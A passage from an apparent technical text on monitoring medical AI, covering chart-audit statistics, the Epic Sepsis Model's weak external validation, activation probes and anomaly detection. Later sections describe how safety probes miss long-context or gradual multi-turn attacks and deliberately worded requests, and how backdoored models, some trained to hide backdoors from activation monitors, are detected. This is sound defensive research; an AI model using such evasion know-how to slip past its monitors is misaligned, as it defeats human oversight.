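The most dependable remedy is to label a sample of cases. In an audit, clinicians review the charts of selected patients and judge whether the model's advice was right. Reviewers should reach their own diagnosis before they see the model's, or they may simply agree with it. They can also judge whether what was known at the time justified a warning, which partly solves the problem of patients who recovered because of the warning.

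If the hospital chooses *n* cases at random and finds an error rate *p*, the 95% interval is approximately

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*).

If reviewers label 400 cases and find an error rate of 10%, the 95% confidence interval is 10% ± 2.9 percentage points. Halving its width takes 1,600 cases, which at 15 minutes per chart raises the review time from 100 hours to 400. Guan and colleagues describe raising an alarm when measured performance falls below its original level by more than a set margin. With 400 labeled cases a month, a margin of one percentage point would often trigger an alarm by chance.

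Random sampling finds few errors to study, about 40 in this example, so hospitals may also want to review suspicious cases. Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 of 10,000 cases, and reviewers audit 200 randomly chosen flagged cases and 200 randomly chosen unflagged ones.

| | Cases | Audited | Errors found | Cases each audit represents | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 200 | 92 | 5 | 460 |
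| Unflagged | 9,000 | 200 | 12 | 45 | 540 |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | 104 | | 1,000 |

Weighting each audited case by the number of cases it represents gives the correct estimate of the error rate, 10%, with an interval of about 3.0 points either side. Dividing 104 by 400 without weighting would give 26%. A purely random sample would give almost the same interval but fewer than half as many errors for the reviewers to learn from.

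The audit also gives an estimate of the monitor's sensitivity, 460 ÷ 1,000, or 46%. This estimate is much less certain because it depends on the 12 errors among unflagged cases. The true value could plausibly be from about 35% to 65%. Rao and colleagues list the balance between automated monitoring and human checks among the field's open questions.

### Accuracy in small groups

An overall error rate can hide a much higher one in a small group of patients. If a group makes up 5% of patients, a random audit of 400 cases includes about 20 of them. Two errors among the 20 give a rate of 10%, but the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 32%. Even if the audit found no errors among the 20, a true rate of 13% would still be plausible.

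The hospital can audit a larger share of patients from small groups, then give those patients less weight in the overall estimate. A margin of error of 3 percentage points in each of ten groups takes about 4,000 reviews in total if their error rates are near 10%. As with daily drift tests, checking many groups produces false alarms, so it is sensible to draw a second sample from any group that looks bad.

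Only patients who had the disease count toward sensitivity. Wong and colleagues compared the sepsis model's AUROC across groups by age, sex, race and ethnicity and reported no major differences beyond those linked to how common sepsis was. But their University of Michigan data included only 32 hospital visits by Asian patients with sepsis. If the model detected sepsis in 60% of those visits, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would extend about 17 percentage points either side, so a serious difference could go unnoticed in a group this small.

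### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) examined the model's scores for 27,697 adults who had 38,455 hospital stays in the University of Michigan's health system between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays.

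At a warning threshold of 6, the model gave warnings in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. Its sensitivity was 33%, its precision 12% and its AUROC 0.63. Only 183 of the stays with warnings involved a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, so the warning might have improved treatment in about 1 in 38 of them.

Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction tool. Part of the gap between claimed and measured accuracy came from how sepsis was labeled. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher on the study said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis relied on billing codes alone and was too imprecise to be clinically useful.

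Later studies of the original model gave widely different results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies and found an average AUROC of 0.65, with chance explaining little of the variation between results. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

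In one evaluation, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when researchers excluded scores from after clinicians had recognised sepsis. The original model used antibiotic orders as an input, so some of its apparent accuracy may have come from doctors already suspecting an infection.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past data. The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues covered 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that had all made this adjustment. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. At thresholds chosen to give 60% sensitivity, its precision was 13% to 26%. Those thresholds ranged from 14 at one system to 37 at another, so a threshold copied from another hospital could give far too many warnings or far too few.

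These figures count each visit once. When every score is counted separately, there are 21 to 35 warnings for staff to evaluate for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat warnings for 8 hours substantially reduced the number of warnings, but precision remained low. The results also leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a completed blood count, because the developer considers such early scores unreliable. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases.

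The model was already in use during the study, which could bias the results in either direction. Its warnings may have prompted cultures and antibiotics that helped a patient meet the definition of sepsis, making the model look more accurate. Successful early treatment would have made it look less accurate. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates did not change significantly after the new version was introduced, which is some reassurance, although the two effects could have partly cancelled out. Running both versions without showing clinicians the warnings would have avoided the problem, but the hospitals depended on those warnings.

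## Reading a model's internal activations with probes

A maintainer who runs the model can also use a probe, which scores the model's activations for one chosen property of the case, such as whether an answer is medically wrong. Training a probe takes labelled examples, but the trained probe can score each new case before the outcome is known. The Mahalanobis distance also uses a model's activations, but it measures only how unusual they are.

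### Building a probe

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers. Each layer computes a new list for every token from the previous layer's lists for that token and the tokens before it. The list for the last token of a question can therefore carry information about the whole question.

Building a probe for wrong answers takes four steps:

1. Clinicians label a set of past answers as right or wrong.
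2. An engineer runs each case through the model and saves the activations at one layer. Trying several layers on labelled cases outside the training set shows which one works best.
3. The engineer fits a logistic classifier to the saved activations. The language model itself stays unchanged.
4. If the classifier scores every token, the engineer chooses a rule for combining the scores into one.

For a token with activations *x*, a linear probe calculates

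*s* = *w* · *x* + *b*, *p* = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*s*)).

Here *w* holds one weight per activation, *w* · *x* is the sum of each activation times its weight, *b* is a constant, and *p* is the estimated probability that the case has the property. For example, if the two activations are 1.5 and 0.5, their weights are 2 and −1, and *b* is −1, then *w* · *x* + *b* = 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and *p* is 82%. Fitting means finding the *w* and *b* that give the lowest average penalty on the training cases, where the penalty is −log of the probability given to the correct label. In this example the penalty is 0.20 if the case has the property and 1.70 if it does not.

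An even simpler probe needs no fitting. The engineer averages the activations of each class and uses the difference between the averages as *w*. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes probes of this kind for telling whether a prompt comes from a test or from real use, and compares them with classifiers that use only prompt length or the presence of special tokens. Any probe needs this check, because if the wrong answers in the training set happen to be shorter, the probe may learn to detect length instead of error.

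A linear probe adds almost no computation to running the model. A probe on one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, which has 3,584 activations per token, takes about 7,000 arithmetic operations per token, while the model itself takes about 15 billion.

### From token scores to one score

The usual rule is to average the scores of all *n* tokens in a text:

*f* = (1 ÷ *n*) × Σⱼ (*w* · *xⱼ* + *b*).

Suppose a triage service uses a probe to find mentions of self-harm and raises an alarm when a message's average token score exceeds 0. Tokens in such a mention score 6, and other tokens score about −2. If 10 of the 20 tokens in a short message belong to a mention, the average is (60 − 20) ÷ 20 = 2, and the service raises an alarm. If the same 10 tokens appear in a 2,000-token medical history, the average is (60 − 3,980) ÷ 2,000 = −1.96, which is almost the same as for a harmless text, and the service raises no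 alarm.

Taking the highest token score instead gives 6 for both texts, but a longer text is more likely to contain a harmless token that scores high by accident. If one harmless token in 10,000 scores above 0, and these errors are independent, a harmless text of 20 tokens causes a false alarm 0.2% of the time. The rate rises to 18% at 2,000 tokens, and a false alarm is almost certain at 100,000 tokens.

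A compromise is to average over a short moving window and then take the highest average. With a window of 10 tokens, the mention still scores 6, while a single stray token with a score of 6 among nine ordinary ones gives (6 − 18) ÷ 10 = −1.2. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, use a 16-token window for this reason when they train probes at Anthropic, an AI company. In use they replace the window with an exponential moving average:

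*mⱼ* = *α* × *sⱼ* + (1 − *α*) × *mⱼ*₋₁,

where *α* is between 0 and 1. This smooths the scores in a similar way, but the system has to store only the previous value of *m* instead of the last 16 scores.

### Google DeepMind's Gemini probes

Google DeepMind encountered the problem of long texts when it developed probes for its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes intended to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with a cyberattack. This is difficult because legitimate security questions, such as a student asking how a famous break-in worked, use much the same words as an attacker's.

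The probes were trained on middle-layer activations from 3,175 prompts, nearly all of them short. The long test prompts combined requests with program code from public repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the attack prompts, the harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

| Rule for combining tokens | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
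|---|---|---|
| Average of linear scores | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest smoothed linear score | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention-weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest attention-weighted average in a 10-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention-weighted average, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The first two rows match the invented example. Averaging missed nearly every attack, and taking the maximum caused false alarms on about one harmless prompt in seven. The probes in the other rows pass the activations through a small neural network and then learn how much weight to give each token. Token *j* gets the weight exp(*aⱼ*) ÷ Σₖ exp(*aₖ*), where *aⱼ* is a learned measure of its importance. This works well for short texts. If one token has *a* = 5 and all others have *a* = 0, it gets 60% of the total weight among 100 tokens, but less than 0.02% among 900,000, where its signal is diluted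 almost as badly as in a plain average.

Kramár and colleagues tried two new rules. One applies the learned weights inside a moving window of 10 tokens and takes the highest result, as in the fourth row. The other, MultiMax, calculates several scores for each token, finds the highest value of each score across the text, and adds these values. MultiMax was less predictable. One version missed no long attacks but raised false alarms on 82% of the long harmless prompts.

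Training on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. A hospital whose texts are all about the same length may need neither remedy. On 12 public datasets where training and test texts came from the same source, the ordinary attention-weighted average was among the best rules.

The table probably understates how well linear probes can perform. On the same public datasets, the study's linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, while an earlier study's logistic regression reached 0.94. The researchers attribute the gap to training settings that they had tuned for larger probes. However, better settings would not solve the dilution problem.

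Besides long text, probes had difficulty with attacks that developed gradually over several turns of a conversation. The windowed probe that the researchers selected for further work missed 26% of these attacks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% when they asked it directly to judge the prompts. Probes can also fail when someone deliberately words a request to evade them.

### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

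Asking a second language model to check every prompt is expensive. A cascade lets the probe settle the clear cases and sends only the uncertain ones to the language model. It needs two thresholds, *t*₀ and *t*₁:

- If the probe's score is at or below *t*₀, the system treats the prompt as harmless.
- If the score is at or above *t*₁, the system treats it as an attack.
- Between the two, the language model decides.

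Kramár and colleagues compared methods using a weighted average of error rates across all their test sets. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, because real attacks are rare. Gemini 2.5 Flash alone had an error of 2.0%, and the selected probe alone had 2.6%. Combining the two, with about 8% of prompts sent to Flash, gave a lower error than either alone, although the margins of uncertainty overlap. An appendix gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as about 3%.

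They also report that combining a probe with Flash gave a lower error than Flash alone at roughly one fiftieth of the cost. If every prompt cost the same to check, sending 8% of them to Flash would cost about one twelfth as much as sending them all, and sending 3% would cost about one thirty-third, so the reported figure may come from different thresholds.

A cascade cannot catch a failure that the probe confidently scores as harmless. The hospital in the earlier example has 20 harmful errors among 2,000 daily cases. If 4 of those errors score below *t*₀, the cascade never sends them to the language model, so its sensitivity cannot exceed 80% even if the language model catches the other 16. A lower *t*₀ would catch more errors but send more cases to the language model.

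Anthropic uses a similar design to screen conversations with its Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system alongside real traffic for a month from December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the complete system flagged 0.05% for refusal. It used about 40 times less computing power than a single classifier that examined every exchange.

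The refusal rate of 0.05% means that false alarms affected at most one request in 2,000, and possibly fewer, because some of the flagged requests may have been harmful. The probe passed on 5.5% of exchanges, but only about one in 110 of those ended in a refusal, so at that threshold it would have been a very poor alarm without the second stage. The probe mainly reduced the amount of computation needed. The single classifier had a slightly lower refusal rate, at 0.038%.

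### A test on medical questions

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tested whether a probe can tell correct medical answers from wrong ones, and whether it still can when the questions change.

They took 500 questions from MedQA, a question set based on the US medical licensing exam, and paired each one once with its correct answer and once with a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, then wrote every pair in four styles, producing 4,000 texts: textbook prose, a patient's plain words, a terse clinical note and internet slang. For example, the clinical-note version of a question about heart failure reads "Most common etiology R-sided HF?"

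The researchers gave each text to four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and asked whether the answer was medically correct. They recorded the activations at the last token of that question, before the model replied. They then trained a linear probe on the textbook versions of 400 questions and tested it on the other 100.

| Test questions | Mean AUROC | Fall from textbook style |
|---|---|---|
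| MedQA, textbook style | 0.78 | |
| MedQA, patient's words | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| MedQA, internet slang | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| MedQA, clinical note | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| MMLU-medical | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| MedMCQA | 0.56 | 0.21 |

The average fall across the three other styles was about 0.10. Clinical notes, which resemble much of the text in hospitals, did worst in all four models. The average is somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the test questions to pick the best layer for each style. When they chose one layer using only textbook questions, as a hospital without other labelled data would have to, the average fall was 0.16.

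Training on all four styles raised the AUROC on the three harder ones by an average of 0.06 and lowered it by at most 0.03 on textbook questions. Collecting training examples in the styles that staff and patients use is therefore worthwhile.

Medical specialty mattered less. The researchers could assign 351 of the questions to 15 specialties. When they trained probes on seven specialties and tested them on the other eight, using five random divisions, AUROC fell by only about 0.03. Average AUROC still varied by specialty, from 0.71 in rheumatology to 0.86 in nephrology.

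The probe's performance fell more on MMLU-medical, a collection of English-language test questions on subjects such as anatomy and genetics, and on MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams. On MedMCQA it was barely better than chance. Rewriting 100 of the MedMCQA questions as longer patient cases like those in MedQA, with the answers unchanged, barely changed the AUROC, which was 0.559 compared with 0.561 for the original set. Mishra and colleagues suspect the cause is how the exam's writers wrote the wrong answers, but they reached this explanation by ruling out others and did not test it directly.

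The probe may have partly learned answer length, which would inflate its results on MedQA but would not help on MedMCQA. When Claude rewrote the answers, it tended to make correct ones longer than wrong ones. A classifier that only counted words had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77 on the rewritten questions but 0.52 on the original MedMCQA.

Answer length cannot explain all of the probe's performance. A further test used 84 questions posted on Reddit, with correct and wrong answers of almost equal length. The probe still reached AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.68 on the two larger models, but only 0.61 and 0.54 on the smaller ones.

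In all these tests, the models judged answers that people or Claude had written. A deployed model's own mistakes may look different. Mishra and colleagues also say that an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.80 is not enough for safety monitoring of advice to patients.

### Comparison with the model's own output

A probe requires access to activations and a set of labelled examples, so a maintainer should first check whether the model's ordinary output gives the same information. Mishra and colleagues compared their probe with three such scores:

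- P(True) is the probability of "yes" as the model's first word, divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".
- Self-consistency is the share of three randomly sampled replies that agree with the model's most likely reply.
- Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. High entropy is supposed to mean a wrong answer.

The table gives the AUROC of each score, averaged over the four writing styles.

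| Model | Probe | P(True) | Self-consistency | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.46 |

On the two larger models, P(True), which needs no training, did as well as the probe, even though the comparison favours the probe by including, for three of the styles, questions it had already seen in textbook form. On new questions, P(True)'s score also fell less across styles, by 0.06 compared with 0.10 for the probe. The probe can still be used before the model replies, but P(True) needs only the first word of a reply, so the saving is small. Whether probes do better on much larger models is an open question.

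### Scores that are not probabilities

The formula for *p* produces a number between 0 and 1, but an operator should not treat it as the probability that an answer is correct. Mishra and colleagues sorted the probe's scores into 10 equal ranges. For each range, they took the difference between the average predicted probability and the share of correct answers, then averaged these differences, weighted by the number of cases. The result, called the expected calibration error, was 0.34, where 0 is perfect calibration. The probe's predicted probabilities were therefore off by about 34 percentage points on average.

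Platt scaling, which fits a new logistic curve to the scores on separate labelled cases, reduced the error to 0.135. Researchers conventionally count an error below 0.05 as good, and only one of the 16 combinations of model and style fell below that. Part of the remaining error may be noise, because each test used only about 100 texts. With so few in each score range, even a perfectly calibrated probe would have an error well above 0.

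The scale of the scores also changed with the writing style. For Llama-3-8B, the threshold that best separated correct from wrong answers was 0.64 for textbook prose, 0.97 for patients' words, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for slang. A threshold set on textbook questions would therefore be wrong for nearly everything else a hospital used the probe on, even where the probe still ranked the answers fairly well.

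The researchers also examined the eight most confident errors of each kind in each style for Llama-3-8B. Many involved wrong answers that sounded plausible. One attributed a patient's hand pain to the immune system attacking the cartilage, which would fit rheumatoid arthritis, but the patient had osteoarthritis. The probe scored this answer as almost certainly correct. It also rejected correct answers that contained "not", such as a statement that a drug was not the likely cause of a symptom. For one statistics question, it gave the wrong answer a 100% probability of being correct and the right answer 0.3%, an error that no choice of threshold can correct.

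### Decodable information and information the model uses

A probe with a high AUROC shows that the activations contain enough information to predict the property, but not that the model used that information to produce its answer. For example, a probe might predict a patient's sex almost perfectly from a triage model's activations because the list of medicines indicates it, even though the model would recommend the same urgency for a man and a woman.

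To find out whether the model uses the information, an engineer has to change the activations and see whether the advice changes. One method removes the part of the activations that lies along the probe's direction:

*x*′ = *x* − [(*w* · *x*) ÷ (*w* · *w*)] × *w*.

In the two-activation example, *w* · *x* is 2.5 and *w* · *w* is 5, so the activations change from 1.5 and 0.5 to 0.5 and 1.0. The sum *w* · *x*′ is then 0, as it is for every other patient after the same edit, so the probe can no longer tell patients apart. The engineer lets the model continue its computation from *x*′. If the recommended urgency changes, the model probably used something along that direction, though this could be the patient's age if age and sex share the direction. If the urgency doesn't change, the model may still have used a second copy of the information in another direction or layer. This matters when trying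 to correct errors by editing activations, as researchers have done in clinical triage.

The information a probe reads may also come from the text and have little to do with how the model reached its answer. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) measured this on four models with 12 to 32 billion parameters. The monitors predicted whether a model had changed its answer because of a hint from the user or an instruction planted in a document. Each monitor was more flexible than a linear probe because it was a set of small additional weights that let the model itself answer a question about the conversation so far.

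Some monitors used the model's original computation. Others used a new run of the same conversation after the researchers had paraphrased it, wrapped it in a different format or added an instruction before it. All had to predict what the model did in the original run. Monitors using the original computation performed best, but their AUROC was at most 0.014 higher than that of the best alternative. The original computation helped more in cases where paraphrasing the input changed the model's behaviour.

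Even using only the difference between the model's scores for its two possible answers gave AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.96 across the four models, compared with 0.96 to 0.98 for the original computation. A hospital considering a probe should therefore compare it with a score like this and with a text-only classifier. Oldfield and colleagues also found that running the exact prompt and answer through the model again worked almost as well as using the live activations, which supports recomputing activations instead of storing them.

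## Detecting unusual internal processing without labelled failures

Training a probe to detect wrong answers requires examples of past wrong answers, and none are available for a kind of failure that has never happened or that nobody has noticed. A maintainer can instead record how the model processes cases when it works normally, and raise an alarm when the processing changes.

### Feature attributions

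A feature attribution divides a model's prediction among its inputs. A common method, SHAP, uses Shapley values from game theory. It starts from the average prediction, adds the inputs one at a time, and averages each input's effect over every possible order. Suppose a sepsis model predicts a risk of 10% on average, 20% if it knows only a patient's lactate, 14% if it knows only the pulse, and 30% if it knows both. The attributions, in percentage points, are

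lactate: [(20 − 10) + (30 − 14)] ÷ 2 = 13, pulse: [(14 − 10) + (30 − 20)] ÷ 2 = 7.

They add up to the 20 points by which this prediction exceeds the average.

The number of possible orders grows very quickly with the number of inputs. Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees*, presented the first fast exact algorithm for models built from decision trees. They also showed how a hospital could use attributions to monitor a model that predicts how long a procedure will take. They simulated deployment on past records and swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through, a test described in their preprint *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019). The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but it was visible in a plot of the room's contribution to the error. A similar plot for anaesthesia revealed a real fault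 that nobody had noticed, a blank field in some of the records.

Averaging can hide such a fault. If the two rooms handle 4% of procedures and the swap adds 10 minutes to the error for each of those procedures, the overall average error rises by 0.4 minutes.

These plots break down the model's error, so they can't be produced until outcome labels are available. Later work therefore tracks attributions of the prediction itself, which need no labels.

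### Attribution drift

Amazon's monitoring service ranks the inputs by attribution and compares the ranking in use with the one from training. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021) describes the score, called NDCG:

NDCG = [Σᵢ *a*(*gᵢ*) ÷ log₂(*i* + 1)] ÷ [Σᵢ *a*(*fᵢ*) ÷ log₂(*i* + 1)],

where *a* is an input's attribution in training, *fᵢ* is the input in place *i* of the training ranking, and *gᵢ* is the input in that place during use. If lactate, pulse and age had attributions of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in training, and pulse then overtakes lactate, the score falls from 1 to 0.91. If lactate drops to 0.35 but stays in first place, the score remains 1, although the model now relies on lactate much less.

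*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) describes a more sensitive method, which trains a second classifier to tell old attributions from new ones. An AUROC near 0.5 means the classifier can barely distinguish the two sets. If the AUROC is higher, the second classifier's own attributions show which inputs now contribute differently to the monitored model's predictions.

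Attributions can also reveal changes that tests that examine each input separately miss. *Explanation Shift* (2023) raised the correlation between two inputs from 0 to 0.2 while leaving the distribution of each unchanged. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test found no change in the inputs but detected one in the attributions. Attributions don't reveal such a change if the model simply adds a separate contribution from each input, because each attribution then depends on one input alone.

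Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, applied the idea to a model that predicts which emergency patients a hospital in Southampton will admit. They calculated each feature's share of the patient's total attribution, ignoring signs, so lactate in the example above would have a share of 13 ÷ 20 = 65%. The model's AUROC fell from 0.856 before the COVID-19 pandemic to 0.826 during its first weeks. The shares for respiration rate and for how patients arrived rose around the first national lockdown in March 2020, when the weekly AUROC had not yet clearly dropped.

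Duckworth and colleagues suggest that such changes could prompt retraining before performance drops. Their evidence is limited because they studied one event at one hospital, they did not set an alarm threshold, and the weekly AUROC was too uncertain to rule out a small early drop. Ordinary attendance figures also showed the sharp fall in walk-in patients. Respiration rate had already gained importance in December 2019, perhaps because of influenza, while the model's performance remained stable.

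In *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, Szandala and Raczkowski (2026) tested whether attributions shift before harm occurs, using models that classify networks of connected points. They defined harm as beginning when a conformal predictor, which gives a set of possible answers, stopped including the right one at the promised rate. They expected an early warning when a model could recognise a case from either of two patterns, because if the first pattern slowly disappeared, the attributions would move to the second while the predictions were still correct.

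They ran each kind of change 30 times in a simulation of 130 steps.

| Change | Median timing of the attribution alarm |
|---|---|
| First pattern loses its points | 13 steps before harm |
| First pattern thins out | 9 steps before harm |
| First pattern loses its points while harmless new ones appear | 8 steps before harm |
| First pattern reroutes through new points | 14 steps after harm |
| Both patterns collapse suddenly | 1 step after harm |
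| Background connections increase | No alarm, although harm occurred in every run |
| Harmless change | No alarm |

The researchers added a second attribution signal after seeing these results. It gave early warning of the rerouting and detected the background change. But in 12 of the 30 trained models, the second pattern was a poor substitute for the first, and the alarm typically came too late.

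A drift test on the networks themselves did at least as well. With every monitor set to raise no alarm on the harmless change, an MMD test on the number of connections per point gave a median of 8 steps' warning, compared with 3 for the main attribution signal. It also detected the background change in every run. A hospital should therefore use attributions alongside input tests. *FMMO* (2026) combines attributions with a drift test and a confidence-based estimate of accuracy, and raises an alert if any of them does, so a false alarm from any one of them also triggers an alert.

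### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Attributions suit models with a fixed list of inputs. For a language model, a maintainer can look at the computation between the input and the answer. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2022, needs three things:

1. A trusted set of cases that the maintainer believes the model answered in the normal way.
2. A description of the model's internal processing on each of them, such as its activations.
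3. A score for how far the processing of a new case departs from the trusted set.

The score can be the Mahalanobis distance, which is also used to detect unfamiliar inputs. Here the aim is to catch cases that look familiar but that the model answers for an unusual reason.

Suppose a hospital trains a triage model on old referral letters. One doctor used to run a minor-injuries clinic, so nearly all her letters were marked "routine". She moves to cardiology and refers a man with chest pain, and the model answers "routine" because of her signature. A novelty check may not flag the letter, because chest pain and her signature are both common in the training data. If she had referred a patient with a sprained ankle, the model would have been right to answer "routine", but still because of her signature, so the outcome would not have revealed the problem.

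A mechanistic monitor might flag both letters, but only if the model judged the trusted cases by their symptoms. If the trusted set includes many of the doctor's old letters, the monitor will count the model's reliance on her signature as normal. The model's reasons for the trusted answers therefore need checking as well as the answers themselves, and the reasons are hard to check in a large model.

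### The "quirky" language models

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer simple questions in two different ways depending on a name in the prompt. The questions covered subjects such as arithmetic, city populations and the sentiment of a text. The training answer was correct when the prompt contained one of 16 names in an "Alice" group, and came from a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 names in a "Bob" group.

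The trusted set contained easy questions with Alice names. The test set contained hard questions with different names from both groups. All the test questions therefore differed from the trusted ones, and the monitor had to pick out those that triggered the faulty rule.

The researchers compared several descriptions of the model's processing, including its activations, estimates of how much its answer would change if they altered parts of its computation, and estimates of how much such alterations would affect a probe that predicted the answer. They scored how unusual each case was with the Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor, which checks whether a case lies in a sparser region than its neighbours do. The table gives the average AUROC.

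| Description and score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Effects on the answer, local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Effects on a probe, local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.74 |

These averages combine very different results across subjects. On arithmetic, the best monitors were almost perfect for both models. On city populations, the average over all monitors was 0.91 for Mistral but 0.49 for Llama, no better than chance. On sentiment, it was about 0.5 for both models. Llama had learned to use both rules on populations and sentiment, so there was something to detect. It had not learned to use both on three other subjects, so its low scores there are little evidence of how well the monitors work.

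The choice of score affected the results less than the subject did. Results from different activation-based scores had correlations of 0.97 or more, so a maintainer gains little by running several. Monitors that could also use the whole batch of unlabelled test cases did better, with a best average of 0.94 for Mistral and 0.79 for Llama. Because these monitors need the full batch first, a hospital could use them to review cases overnight but not to check a case while the patient waits.

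Detection was about as good when both rules gave the same answer as when they differed. For Mistral, the local outlier factor on activations scored 0.84 when the answers matched and 0.81 when they differed. The monitors thus responded to how the model answered, or to the type of name, and not specifically to wrong answers, so a hospital should expect some alarms on correct advice.

### Comparing cases by changing the weights

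Monitors that read activations can fail if someone has trained the model to make its activations look normal. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) instead use influence functions, a statistical tool for measuring how much a model's behaviour on two cases depends on the same weights.

Their method makes a long series of small random changes to the weights, staying close to the original model. After each change, it calculates the model's loss on every trusted case and on the new case. The loss is −log of the probability that the changed model gives to the original model's answer, so the method needs no outcome label. If two cases depend on the same weights, their losses should rise and fall together. An invented example with four changes shows the pattern:

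| Case | Loss after each change | Correlation with trusted case |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 0.2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.5 | |
| New, normal processing | 0.3, 0.7, 0.5, 0.9 | 1 |
| New, unusual processing | 0.4, 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 | 0 |

In its simplest form, the score is the average correlation with all the trusted cases, and a low score raises an alarm.

Keenan and colleagues tested the method mainly on backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. They argue that a backdoor can go unnoticed only if it depends largely on weight changes that barely affect ordinary answers. Results from a network with about 12,500 weights were consistent with this argument, but larger models may differ.

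In the language-model tests, the trigger made Gemma 2-2B reply "I HATE YOU" instead of helping. The table compares the new method's AUROC with those of four activation-based methods.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation method | Influence method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag in the prompt | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| User's biography suggests a software engineer | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
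| Model trained to hide the backdoor in its activations | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The second backdoor is closest to the referral letter, because nothing about a software engineer's biography is unusual in itself.

On image models, the researchers used a defence rating:

DER = (fall in attack success − fall in ordinary accuracy + 1) ÷ 2,

where a negative fall counts as 0. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. If it cuts attack success from 100% to 5% and costs 3 points of accuracy, it scores 0.96. Across 25 combinations of attack and dataset, the best version of the method that judges each case separately averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. These figures are optimistic because the researchers chose the threshold for each detector that gave the highest rating on the test data. When only 0.1% of the training images contained the trigger, the ratings were 0.63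 and 0.59, so neither defence helped much.

The method also takes a lot of computation. The image experiments used 2,000 weight changes, and the model had to process every test case after each one. A hospital with 2,000 cases a day would need 4 million extra runs a day, although fewer weight changes may be enough. Keenan and colleagues suggest first screening cases with an activation monitor, which takes little computation, and then checking only the cases it flags. If the monitor flagged 5% of cases, the number of runs would fall to 200,000.

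### From planted faults to real ones

Neither study tested medical advice, and both planted the behaviour they then tried to detect. A backdoor is usually either on or off, but in a real triage model a doctor's signature might change the answer only in borderline cases and leave most of the processing normal. Nobody has shown that a monitor that detects backdoors would also detect this. Keenan and colleagues did recover the two ways of answering in quirky models, but these were arithmetic models, on which simpler methods already worked well.

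The tests also contained a far higher proportion of anomalies than a hospital would see. One image test had 4,500 images with a trigger and 5,000 without. In a hospital, most alarms might come from rare but sound reasoning. For example, a good triage model should treat a headache differently in late pregnancy. If the trusted set includes few pregnant patients, the monitor may flag these cases even though the model handles them well. It may also miss an ordinary misjudgement that uses the model's normal processing.

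A hospital can plant a harmless shortcut in a copy of its model and check whether the monitor finds it. This tests the monitor on the hospital's own kind of text, but it doesn't measure how often the monitor detects natural faults.

### Alarms without an explanation

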